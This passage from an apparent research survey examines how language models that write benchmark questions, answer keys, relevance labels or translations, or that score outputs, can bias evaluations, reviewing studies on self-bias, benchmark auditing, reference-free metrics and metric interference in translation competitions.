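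Balog and colleagues found no preference for machine-written text. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query–passage pairs and asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to grade both versions. The rewritten passages got slightly lower grades. Replacing the originals with the rewritten passages didn't significantly change the perfect oracle's score. They tested only one combination of writer and judge, on a task where style matters less than in an essay, so a preference could still appear with other models or tasks.

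### Levels and rankings on synthetic test collections

A model can write the queries as well as the labels. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) studied a TREC collection with 51 real queries, plus 18 written by GPT-4 and 13 by the older model T5. People and GPT-4 had each graded the results, so Rahmani and colleagues could estimate how much of a system's score came from the judge, how much from the query's author and how much from a match between the judge and the system.

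They used a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that also allows each search system its own typical score. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 J + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 (J \times G) + \text{other terms},$$

where $J$ is 1 if GPT-4 was the judge and $G$ is 1 if the search system was based on a GPT model. The coefficient $\beta_1$ measures GPT-4's general leniency, which inflates score levels. The interaction coefficient $\beta_3$ measures extra leniency towards systems like itself, which can change the ranking.

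GPT-4's general leniency as a judge was large, adding 0.207 to NDCG, which has a maximum of 1. The extra benefit to GPT-based systems was 0.018, which was not statistically significant. On mean average precision, the general effect was 0.069 and the extra benefit to GPT-based systems was 0.032, which was significant. These figures aren't simple averages, because the regression also lets GPT-4's leniency vary with features such as query length. But the general effect was clearly larger than the extra benefit on both metrics.

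GPT-4 was lenient mostly at the bottom of the scale. It gave a 1 to many passages that people considered irrelevant, but was slightly more reluctant than people to award the top grade. Systems scored higher on the synthetic queries, which tended to be longer than real ones. GPT-4 showed no consistent preference for queries it had written itself. Its judgments raised systems' scores on those queries when measured by mean average precision, but lowered them when measured by NDCG.

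Rahmani and colleagues conclude that synthetic collections can badly distort absolute scores but may affect comparisons between systems less. That seems right for systems whose scores are far apart, but an extra 0.032 is enough to reverse the ranking of two systems with close scores. The study also covers only one collection, with few synthetic queries.

### When the report writer and the question writer share a model

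To grade long reports, graders often check for a list of facts that a good report should contain, known as nuggets. *DoGMaTiQ* generates nuggets by having a language model read source documents and write questions, such as how tall the Statue of Liberty is, along with acceptable answers. The method then merges duplicate questions and keeps the best 20 for each topic. A report's score is the share of those questions it answers.

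Its developers tested the method on 59 systems from a 2025 TREC competition and compared the results with those from human-written questions. The same automatic grader checked the reports against both sets of questions, so only the questions differed. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions, the ranking of systems correlated with the ranking from human-written questions at a tau of 0.734. With questions from Meta's Llama 3.3, tau was 0.319.

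Ten of the 59 systems used Crucible, a report generator that also works from nuggets and uses Llama. These systems scored much higher on Llama's questions than on the human ones, and formed a separate cluster in a plot of the scores. This could have happened without anyone intending to game the evaluation, because the same model had in effect decided which facts to put in the report and which to ask about.

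The developers attribute Llama's poor result mainly to this circularity. They expect Crucible would gain the same advantage on Claude's questions if it ran on Claude, so the safeguard is using different models to write the questions and to run Crucible, not any special quality of Claude.

Two results suggest that circularity isn't the whole explanation. The developers reran the comparison using only the system each team had marked as its highest priority, 12 in all. Tau rose to 0.485 for Llama's questions but was still well below the 0.748 for Claude's. The developers also noticed that Llama's questions were less tailored to what each user had asked for. Recalculating tau without the ten Crucible systems would show how much of the gap comes from circularity.

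The gap between Claude's and Llama's questions also depends on how the rankings are compared. Both sets of questions produced rankings with a tau of 0.505 against the ranking from people who wrote their own questions and checked the reports themselves. Claude's questions did clearly better only on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top places. Human-written questions with the automatic grader reached 0.578, so most of the disagreement with people came from something other than who wrote the questions.

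### Benchmarks written entirely by a model

When a model writes both the questions and the answers, it could benefit by choosing topics it knows well, phrasing questions in a way it finds easy to understand, or putting its own mistakes in the answer key. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured these effects separately in *SILENCER*.

They had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each generate a mathematics benchmark and a language-understanding benchmark. All seven then took every test. Some of the benchmarks were harder than others, so Yuan and colleagues divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models on the same test:

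$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy of the model}}{\text{average accuracy of the reference models}}.$$

A model's self-bias is its $R$ on the benchmark it wrote minus its $R$ on an established human-made benchmark. Suppose a model scores 50% on the human-made test, where the average is also 50%, and 66% on its own test, where the average is 60%. Its $R$ is 50/50 = 1.0 on the human-made test and 66/60 = 1.1 on its own, so its self-bias is 0.1. The actual average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

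To find the cause, the researchers had the model supply only one part of the test at a time. To isolate the effect of wording, they had the model rephrase human-written questions and kept the human answers. To isolate the choice of questions, they used reworded versions of the model's own questions, with answers from another source. To isolate the answers, they left the human-written questions unchanged and had the model supply the answer key.

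| What the model contributed | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The whole benchmark | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Wording only | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions only | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answers only | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Wrong answers in the key are by far the biggest cause. The model tends to repeat its mistakes when it takes the test, and they count as correct because they match the key. Yuan and colleagues estimate that wrong answers make up 67% of the sum of the three parts in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The parts add up to more than the full effect, so they must overlap. The model's answers alone reproduced about nine-tenths of the full effect in mathematics and even more in language understanding.

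The figure for the choice of questions is less certain. Estimating it called for people to reword and answer the generated questions, but Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini because human annotation would have been impractical. Two of the seven models are also from OpenAI and may share some of o3-mini's errors.

Some models scored unusually well on the human-made benchmarks used as a baseline, apparently because test questions had leaked into their training data. By comparison, those models seemed to do badly on every generated benchmark, including their own, so the average self-bias may be an underestimate.

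### Mixing the generators

Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy called Silencer, which combines several models and treats each cause separately. The models pool their lists of topics before writing questions. Afterwards, they rephrase one another's questions so that no test is in a single model's style. Each model also sees the others' answers and reasoning and may correct its own answer key.

The last step merges the benchmarks, giving more weight to a benchmark if the models' scores on it correlate well with their scores on the merged benchmark. Changing the weights changes the merged benchmark, so the calculation repeats until the weights settle. In a check against human-made tests, benchmarks with more self-bias tended to get lower weights.

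Silencer reduced self-bias to nearly zero and raised the average correlation between models' scores on generated and human-made benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. That is a substantial improvement for someone who needs a test in a field with no human-made benchmark.

But the weighting has the same weakness as Dawid and Skene's model of annotators, since it treats agreement with the group as a sign of quality. If six models make the same mistake and the seventh doesn't, the seventh's benchmark could lose weight for being right. Measuring self-bias doesn't reveal this problem, because a mistake that all the models make raises the reference average along with each model's own score. Even when self-bias is zero and no generator has an advantage over the others, the answer key may still contain errors that they all make.

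### Who should write the reference answers?

Since wrong answers cause most of the inflation, it makes sense to focus human effort on the answer key. Experiments by Krumdick and colleagues support this. They compared judge models given an expert's reference answer with judge models given one written by a model, sometimes the judge itself. A judge that can't answer a question will probably write a wrong reference for it and then mark down correct responses.

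The quality of the reference could matter more than the quality of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with human annotators more when it had high-quality references than GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did with model-written ones. An evaluator with a limited budget may therefore do better to pay experts for reference answers and use a cheap model for grading. The answers are also the better investment because the evaluator can reuse them for every system tested, but must repeat the grading each time.

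## Can models find and fix the wrong answers in a benchmark?

Models can also shape a test that people wrote. Benchmark makers often keep only the questions that current models get wrong, because easy ones no longer separate the best systems. They also use models to look for mistakes in an existing answer key. Both practices rely on finding questions where a model's answer differs from the key, which can happen either because the question is hard or because the key is wrong.

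### Keeping the questions that models fail

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have the wrong answer in the key. A model answers 90% of the 950 correctly keyed questions correctly and is marked wrong on all 50 miskeyed ones. If the test's maker keeps only the questions the model was marked wrong on, 95 correctly keyed and 50 miskeyed questions remain. The share of miskeyed questions has risen from 5% to 34%, and a system that never made a mistake would score 66%.

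In general, if a share $e$ of the keys is wrong and the model fails a share $q$ of the sound questions, the share of wrong keys in the finished test is

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)\,q}.$$

Building a test from the questions a model fails is unfair to that model, which scores zero on it. An equally good model with unrelated mistakes would score about 59%. Using a better model to select the questions raises the share of wrong reference answers in the test. If the model failed only 5% of the questions whose reference answers are correct, 51% of the test's reference answers would be wrong.

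Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 very hard academic questions, selected by trying candidate questions on leading models and rejecting those the models could answer. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the exam using subject experts and repeated attempts by several models. The audit approved 668 questions as released, corrected 1,143 and left the other 689 unresolved.

Some of those corrections changed only an answer's explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so the models' results give a better idea of how many corrections did affect them. Seven models gained 8 to 12 points on the whole test, and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. The ratio of those gains implies that about a quarter of the questions had changed in one of these ways. This doesn't prove that the selection caused the errors, since very hard questions are also hard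 for people to write and check.

The corrections left the seven models in the same order on the full test, except that they broke a tie. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. Researchers at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, carried out the audit, but there is no sign that the corrections favoured Qwen3-Max, which gained only 8.2 points.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, also selected questions that models got wrong, but chose ones that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts. The Google team then wrote four variants of each question, which also had to make at least one model fail, producing 315 families of five questions.

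Four people independently answered the original question in each family, and the team kept the 251 families where at least three of them matched the answer key. A further audit removed 115 of those for ambiguous questions, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task, leaving 136 families of four questions each. The human solvers had attempted only the original questions, so they couldn't have caught faults in the variants.

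In a later check, Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers from the 18 tested models that had been marked wrong and judged that only 3% might be right. This suggests that the audit removed most of the incorrect answer keys that models would flag. However, the tested models' answers had helped guide the audit, so it was more likely to find errors that lowered those models' scores than errors that raised them.

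### Why most flags are false alarms

The simplest way to look for wrong answer keys is to recheck the questions that almost every model gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this for a set of statistics exams, flagging questions that at most one model answered correctly. Two of the flagged questions, both from a high-school exam, had wrong keys. The others were difficult, depended on images or referred to questions the models couldn't see.

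Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, flagged 1,140 questions in cybersecurity benchmarks where most models disagreed with the answer key. An automated checker that consulted search results examined 998 of them. It confirmed that the key was wrong on 238 (23.8%), upheld the key on 653, and did neither on the remaining 107.

The 23.8% is the precision of the flags, the share of checked flags that were right. It isn't the share of wrong labels in the benchmarks, because the models had picked out the most suspicious questions. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions and 500 wrong labels. If models flag 1,000 questions, including 240 with wrong labels, the precision is 24%, but the benchmark's error rate is 5%. The audit also misses 260 errors, which aren't reflected in the precision. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to check a random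 sample that included unflagged questions.

### Using the pattern of disagreement

When models disagree with a benchmark's answer key, the question may be hard or the key may be wrong. Counting the disagreements doesn't distinguish these cases, but checking whether strong or weak models disagree can help. On a hard question with a correct key, strong models match the key more often than weak ones. If the key is wrong, weak models may match it by guessing, while strong models find the right answer and are marked wrong.

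Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a statistical test. Item response theory, which comes from the study of human exams, describes how the chance of matching the key changes with ability:

$$P = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty. The chance of a match approaches $c$ for very weak models and $d$ for very strong ones, and $a$ controls how sharply it changes between them. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each question twice, once with $d$ fixed at 1 and once at 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models match the key less often, and the question is suspect.

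They applied this to 114 models' answers on seven benchmarks. One suspect item asked about business etiquette in Japan, and the response labeled as better claimed that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Leaving aside items with no clear best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspect labels were wrong. Simply counting disagreements among the ten strongest models was almost as precise, at 91.5%.

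For those precision figures, GPT-5.4 classified labels as wrong by combining the judgements of several strong models, so the 95% partly measures agreement between two ways of using strong models. Land and Bikel inspected flagged items by hand to find out what had gone wrong, but the precision figures don't come from that inspection.

The method also identified a model that may have benefited from wrong labels. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them, matched 78% of the detected wrong labels, while similar models matched 38%. Correcting the labels would therefore lower its score more than theirs. Land and Bikel think that test data may have leaked into its training, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

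### What happens to the leaderboard

Benchmarks for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, can fail in more ways than a list of questions can. For example, the instructions may omit something the grader requires, or the grader may reject valid solutions. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for such faults in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, some for agents and some with ordinary questions. It flagged a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks, including 13.2% of those in mathematics and 42.2% of those in safety and alignment.

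These are also rates of flagged faults, not confirmed ones. People reviewed 56 of the major faults and fully agreed with 73% of them. The audit also misses faults. A version using Claude Opus 4.6 clearly identified 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently fixed.

Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks and recalculated the scores from existing results to see how much the faults affected rankings. On the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems kept their places, but others moved by up to eight places. An agent based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from 15th to 7th, and one based on Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 5th to 13th. The two had been only two points apart and ended up half a point apart in the opposite order. Claude-based systems were among both the biggest risers and the biggest fallers, so the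 audit shows no obvious bias towards the auditor's own model family.

The ranking depends heavily on which flagged tasks the researchers remove. A coding agent called Warp originally ranked 11th, but it ranked 4th when they removed tasks with major or minor faults and 15th when they removed only those with major faults. The ranking below the top three is therefore too unstable to support claims about which system is better.

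Removing the flagged tasks raised every leading system's score, by 11 to 13 points under the broader rule. The increase alone doesn't show that the tasks were faulty, since removing sound but difficult tasks would also raise scores. Wang and colleagues warn that developers could selectively exclude flagged tasks to inflate their results, so they released the evidence for each flag instead of a "cleaned" leaderboard.

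### Errors that no model disputes

An audit based on disagreement can't find a wrong key that the models agree with. Land and Bikel's method, for example, starts by setting aside 1,685 items on which every text-generating model gave the same answer. Most of these answers matched the key, and the method won't flag any of those keys that are wrong.

Correcting the wrong answers in a key where a model's answers differ can leave the model's advantage from shared errors unchanged. Suppose a test's answer key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions. A model gives the same wrong answer as the key on 20 of those and answers everything else correctly, so its true accuracy is 98%. It scores 97%, while a perfect system scores 95%. People then check every question where the model's answer differs from the key and correct the other 30 errors. The key's accuracy rises from 95% to 98%, but the model now scores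 100% and the perfect system 98%. The model still has an undeserved two-point lead, and repeating the audit with the same model would not find the remaining 20 errors, because its answers now all match the key.

A second danger is replacing flagged labels with the models' majority answer. Doing this for the 998 flags that Berriche and colleagues checked would have fixed up to 238 labels and broken the 653 that the checker upheld. Models that usually side with the majority would have gained points from both changes, and any model would have lost points where it had correctly disagreed with the majority.

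Unanimous agreement among models is not enough to justify correcting a benchmark's answer key. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) found 134 questions in the image benchmark MMStar on which all the readable answers from three models chose the same option, and that option differed from the key. They call these questions only candidates for review, because the models' mistakes are related. When two models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% if their answers had been unrelated. In some of these cases the key may be wrong and both models right, so the figures could overstate how often the models share errors.

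Models can also share a misconception that gets stronger as they see more well-known questions. Kelly and colleagues attribute 8% of the wrong answers on their test to models accepting a false premise or solving the familiar version of a puzzle whose details had changed. An audit by majority vote could change the key for such a question from the right answer to the familiar one.

### Models propose, people decide

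*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* shows how to use model disagreement more safely. The task is to choose which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, such as whether "study" means an investigation or the report that describes it. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) started with 4,917 test items whose labels a linguist had corrected in 2022. They ran GPT-5.5 in eight configurations and flagged the 363 items where at least six gave a different answer from the label.

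Three professional lexicographers then chose a sense independently, without seeing the existing label or which sense a model preferred. A label changed only if two of them agreed on a different one. The team changed 211 labels, kept 96, and removed the other 56 items, where the lexicographers either couldn't answer or all disagreed. The lexicographers were still subject to some influence, because the screen highlighted senses that earlier annotators or models had proposed, though it didn't say which came from whom.

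Philippov and colleagues then scored the same predictions against three sets of labels for the 4,861 remaining items.

| System | Original labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

SANDWiCH, a specialised system, scored higher than all three general-purpose models on the original labels but about ten points lower on the latest labels. Most of that reversal had already appeared with the 2022 labels, which were finished before these models existed, so GPT-5.5's flags can't have caused that part.

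The last step is less neutral, because GPT-5.5 helped to select the corrections used in the scoring. With those corrections, it rose from last of the three general-purpose models to first, though its lead over Claude Fable 5 is not statistically significant. It gained 3.8 points, compared with 3.3 for Claude Fable 5 and 2.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other two models also improved without taking part in the flagging, so most of GPT-5.5's gain probably reflects better labels rather than bias in its favour.

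The method could still favour language models as a group. A label could change only if GPT-5.5 disputed it, so the key kept any errors that specialised systems would have disputed but GPT-5.5 did not. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge this "structural tailwind" and don't claim to know the benchmark's overall error rate. Five other model families unanimously disputed only 0.35% of the unreviewed labels, but they would miss any errors they shared with the key. Having lexicographers review a random sample of unflagged items would be a better check.

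The study's strongest evidence comes from a separate experiment on training data. GPT-5.5 relabelled all 226,036 examples in SemCor, a standard training collection, and changed 21% of the existing labels. No person reviewed the changes. The researchers retrained three older systems, including ConSeC, changing only the labels, and tested them on the original benchmark, which people had labelled without any of these models.

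All three systems improved on those human labels, by 2.4 to 3.4 points. They should have done worse if GPT-5.5 had mainly added its own mistakes to the training data. The gains came from words used in less common senses, while accuracy on the most common senses fell slightly, so the systems hadn't just learned to choose the most common meaning more often.

The apparent benefit varied widely with the choice of test labels. The BEM system gained 3.4 points on the original labels, 6.2 on the linguist's 2022 labels and 7.9 on the 2026 labels. Cleaner labels can reveal improvements that errors in the test had hidden, but Philippov and colleagues base their conclusion on the two older sets. GPT-5.5 supplied the training labels and also helped choose which of the 2026 test labels to review.

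## Does scoring without a reference answer avoid the problem?

If wrong reference answers distort scores, an evaluator might try to do without them. Reference-free scoring grades an output using only the input, so it compares a translation only with the original text. This saves the cost of hiring translators and works on text that nobody has translated. But Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that a reference-free scorer has a built-in reference answer, which is the output it would rate highest.

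### The scorer as a translator

A translation model gives a number $\theta(x,y)$ to each possible translation $y$ of a source text $x$. To translate, it searches for the $y$ with the highest number:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \theta(x,y).$$

A reference-free metric $M(x,y)$ takes the same two inputs and also returns a number, so someone could translate with it in the same way, by searching for

$$y_M = \arg\max_y M(x,y).$$

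A reference-based metric also needs a human translation, which a system doesn't have when it translates.

Deutsch and colleagues conclude that the perfect system according to $M$ is already known, since it is the one that outputs $y_M$. They also conclude that systems with similar outputs will score well. Finally, a system whose translation is better than $y_M$ can lose points for differing from it, as Soboroff argued about search engines.

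The first conclusion is true by definition, but it applies to every grader who works without a reference, including a bilingual person. It doesn't show that the grader is biased or that anyone can find the top-scoring output. A program can check without error whether two numbers multiply to a given product, but that doesn't help it find the factors of a very large number. Translation is more vulnerable to this kind of search because existing systems can supply good candidates.

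The second conclusion also assumes that scores fall as outputs become less like $y_M$. A scorer that gave full marks to every correct translation wouldn't favour any of them. The third assumes that the scorer can't recognise a translation better than its own, although people often recognise better writing than they could produce. A good discriminator therefore doesn't have to share a generator's biases. Whether it does depends largely on how it was trained and has to be tested experimentally.

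### A hangover becomes a cat

Deutsch and colleagues tested three metrics. Prism-src is a translation model that scores a translation by the average log-probability it assigns to the words. COMET-QE is trained to predict human ratings of translations. QuestEval scores a summary by generating questions from both the article and the summary, then checking whether each text answers the questions generated from the other.

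For each metric, the researchers built a system to maximise the score. For Prism-src, they had the metric's own model translate. For COMET-QE, they took the best candidates from an existing translation system and picked the one with the highest score. For QuestEval, they built each summary by repeatedly adding the article sentence that raised the score most. They compared the results with entries from the 2019 competition at WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, and with two collections of machine-written summaries.

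Each of these systems came first on the metric it was built for. In German-to-English translation, candidates picked by COMET-QE scored 0.478 on that metric, while the best competition entry scored 0.347. But on metrics that compare outputs with human references, the optimised outputs were often average or worse. On one collection, the QuestEval summaries were among the worst by ROUGE-2, which counts the pairs of adjacent words that a summary shares with the reference.

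One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The word for hangover, *Kater*, also means "cat", and Prism-src's translation says the man has "only one powerful cat". Prism-src scored this translation −0.4 and the correct human translation −1.6, where higher is better. The same error produced both the mistranslation and its high score.

Prism-src and QuestEval often ranked human writing below machine output. In German-to-English translation, only one system had a lower Prism-src score than the human references. COMET-QE showed less of this bias, and Deutsch and colleagues suggest this is because it was trained on human ratings, including some of human translations. That fits the view that the bias comes from a scorer's training and not just from the lack of a reference.

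The main weakness of these experiments is that nobody rated the optimised outputs. The experiments relied on reference-based metrics instead, which can underrate a good translation that is worded differently from the reference. The cat example is wrong by any standard, but the average quality of the optimised outputs is uncertain.

To test whether resemblance raises scores, Deutsch and colleagues used each metric's own best output as the reference and measured how similar other systems' outputs were to it. For translation, this similarity correlated with the metric's scores at an average of 0.95 for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE. Even an unbiased metric would show some correlation, because good translations of the same text tend to be similar. An earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that Prism-src ranked systems too highly for resembling its own output. Deutsch and colleagues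 reply that the bias exists even if that study didn't find that it harmed the rankings, which is a large concession if an evaluator only wants a ranking.

### When probability stands in for quality

Prism-src belongs to a family of metrics that treat a text's probability as a measure of its quality. In the simplest version, the score of a text with words $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x),$$

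so a text scores well if the model finds each next word predictable. A model usually finds its own output predictable, which makes this the clearest case of a scorer that is also a generator.

Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, tested 20 scorers built on older models such as BART, T5 and GPT-2 on news summaries. The scorers tended to give higher marks to summaries from their own model, especially when the scorer and the writer had the same size and training. The effect was stronger without a reference. Some scorers also gave higher marks to longer summaries, so not all of the inflation came from a shared model.

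Likelihood bias is a metric's tendency to overrate predictable text, whoever wrote it. *ContrastScore* (Wang, Larionov and colleagues, 2025) measures it as the correlation between a text's probability and how much higher the metric rates the text than people do. For a metric based on Llama 8B, the correlation was 0.35 on translations. A simple correction subtracts a tenth of a smaller model's probability for each word from the larger model's, and uses the absolute difference in place of the original probability. This reduced the correlation to 0.14 but didn't eliminate it, and agreement with human ratings improved slightly, from 0.566 to 0.572.

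In 2025, UvA-MT, a team from the University of Amsterdam, entered a model in WMT's translation competition and used the same model's probabilities to grade all the entries, including its own. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared scorers of this kind with human ratings using soft pairwise accuracy, which measures whether a scorer orders pairs of systems as people do and with similar confidence. A perfect score is 1. UvA-MT's scorer got 0.466, lower than the 0.509 of a control scorer that had no access to the translations.

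### Metric interference

Developers can use a translation scorer to choose among finished outputs, as they can with Umbrela in search. They can also use it to select training data or reward a model during training. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for then evaluating the system with the same metric or a related one.

A hidden reference doesn't prevent this. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, a system generates a set $C$ of candidate translations and treats each one as a stand-in reference for the others. It then outputs the candidate with the best average score:

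$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in C} \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h' \in C} M(x,h,h').$$

A developer can therefore optimise a reference-based metric without seeing the real reference.

Pombal and colleagues tried this with 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2, a translation model. The table shows some of the English-to-Chinese results. COMET and BLEURT are trained metrics that use a reference, CometKiwi is a trained metric that doesn't, and chrF counts the character sequences a translation shares with the reference.

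| Method of choosing the translation | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 |

Each metric gave its highest score to the system that had used it to choose translations. A gain of more than one COMET point would normally mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues think that figure is too high here. Some of the gain may be real, since earlier studies found that people prefer translations chosen this way. The fall in chrF doesn't establish that the translations got worse, because chrF can give low scores to good translations that use different words from the reference.

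Switching to another metric is the usual precaution, but it may fail. CometKiwi's scores rose both times, even though the experiment never used it to choose translations. Trained metrics often have similar designs and training data, so they can share biases that human raters don't have. In the 2024 WMT competition, a version of Tower-v2 that used MBR with COMET ranked first by automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs that Pombal and colleagues studied, but not in the human evaluation.

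Using a metric to filter training data had a milder effect. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of a small model on 80,000 examples chosen from 10 million, either at random or by one of three reference-free metrics. By most metrics, filtering helped, but each metric tended to score the model trained on its own selection more favourably, so it was hard to tell which filter was best.

They also propose a correction that replaces the inflated scores with a statistical model's predictions. The model is trained to predict COMET scores from other metrics' scores, using translations from systems that didn't use COMET. On comparisons involving Tower-v2, the correction raised average agreement with people only from 0.8277 to 0.8278, and from 0.678 to 0.685 among the strongest systems. Agreement reached 0.851 when the correction used only reference-based metrics, but 0.820, lower than with uncorrected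 COMET, when it used only reference-free ones.

### Should reference-free scores rank systems?

Deutsch and colleagues advise using reference-free scores only for diagnosis, such as flagging translations that need a person's attention, and not for measuring progress. The translation field hasn't followed this advice. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the automatic ranking for most languages combined two reference-based metrics with three reference-free scores. The organisers mixed the two kinds because they fail in different ways.

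Of the 36 teams in that competition, 11 reported using MBR and nine used reference-free scoring to improve their output. Some teams trained their systems on one of the scores used in the official automatic ranking. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that such methods might bias the automatic results and said that human ratings would replace them. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably below the best systems. They still rated it the best of the smaller, openly available systems.

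The organisers also used the automatic ranking to choose which systems received a human evaluation. They aimed for 18 systems per language pair, giving some priority to smaller systems, and the rest kept their automatic rank as the official result. Interference could therefore deprive an honest competitor of the human ratings that would have corrected its rank.

Reference-free scores can still be accurate. In Lavie and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4.1 without a reference reached a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.849, level with the best reference-based scorer, even though GPT-4.1 was also one of the translators. But scorers with both reference-based and reference-free versions did better with a reference.

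| Scorer | Ranking systems, with reference | Ranking systems, without | Ranking single passages, with reference | Ranking single passages, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.549 | 0.499 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.539 | 0.524 |

Lavie and colleagues then removed the translation systems that developers might have tuned to a metric. Accuracy rose from 0.681 to 0.747 for MetricX-25 without a reference, and from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET, which uses a reference. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 and chrF hardly changed, so the remaining systems weren't simply easier to rank.

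These results suggest that the advice is too strict for systems whose developers didn't use the scorer or a closely related one. It is sound for a public competition, where everyone has access to the scorer and a reason to want a better score. The practice continues. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that samples several candidates and chooses among them by a series of votes. The team reports that this method agrees much better with human judgement than the standard methods of choosing by metric.

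### What a flawed reference adds

The case for references was simpler when human translations were clearly better than machine ones. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found in *REBEAL* that the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in WMT's detailed human evaluations of 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. Annotators marked errors in 19% to 87% of the reference passages, depending on the language pair.

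A flawed reference can still supply information that the systems and the scorer lack. If a system translates *Kater* as "cat" where it means a hangover, a reference from a translator who knows that meaning will reveal the error, even if the reference has other mistakes. In ContrastScore's tests, adding a reference raised a small Llama model's agreement with human ratings from 0.456 to 0.521 but lowered a larger one's from 0.566 to 0.536. The larger model may have known the languages well enough to judge translations better from the source text alone.

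Knowledge of the language matters for reference-free scoring too. In 2025, people rated the Icelandic human reference 20 points higher than the best machine translation on a 100-point scale. Command A, one of the organisers' reference-free judges, scored that reference 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that Command A underrated it, since its developers hadn't optimised it for Icelandic.

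Poor references do the most harm to metrics that depend on exact wording. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs where the human reference was clearly the best translation with pairs where it ranked low. In the second group, chrF's accuracy was 0.15 lower and COMET's was 0.04 lower, while several reference-free judges did better. The groups contain different languages, so reference quality may not explain the whole difference.

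Kim and colleagues tried to isolate the effect by damaging good references in seven ways and rescoring fixed translations from nine systems. Most kinds of damage hardly changed the rankings, but swapping names reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 system pairs under chrF and raised chrF scores by an average of 43 points. This is strange because a wrong name in the reference should reduce its overlap with a correct translation. The increase was also larger when fewer names changed. The altered references may have resembled the tested translations in other ways, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of wrong names.

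They recommend reporting a reference-based score beside a reference-free one, since a large gap between the two can reveal a bad reference. In their tests, the gap was good at detecting references that belonged to a different sentence or contained untranslated text. The gap between xCOMET and its reference-free counterpart was no better than chance at detecting references with swapped names.

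## Do judge models favour their own outputs?

GPT-4.1 graded translations at WMT without a reference, including some that it had produced. Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants.

Evaluators run judge models in three main ways. In a pairwise choice, the judge picks the better of two answers. Evaluators usually run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. In direct grading, the judge scores a single answer with a number. With a checklist, the judge checks whether an answer meets each of several criteria, such as "advises calling an ambulance", and the score depends on how many the answer meets.

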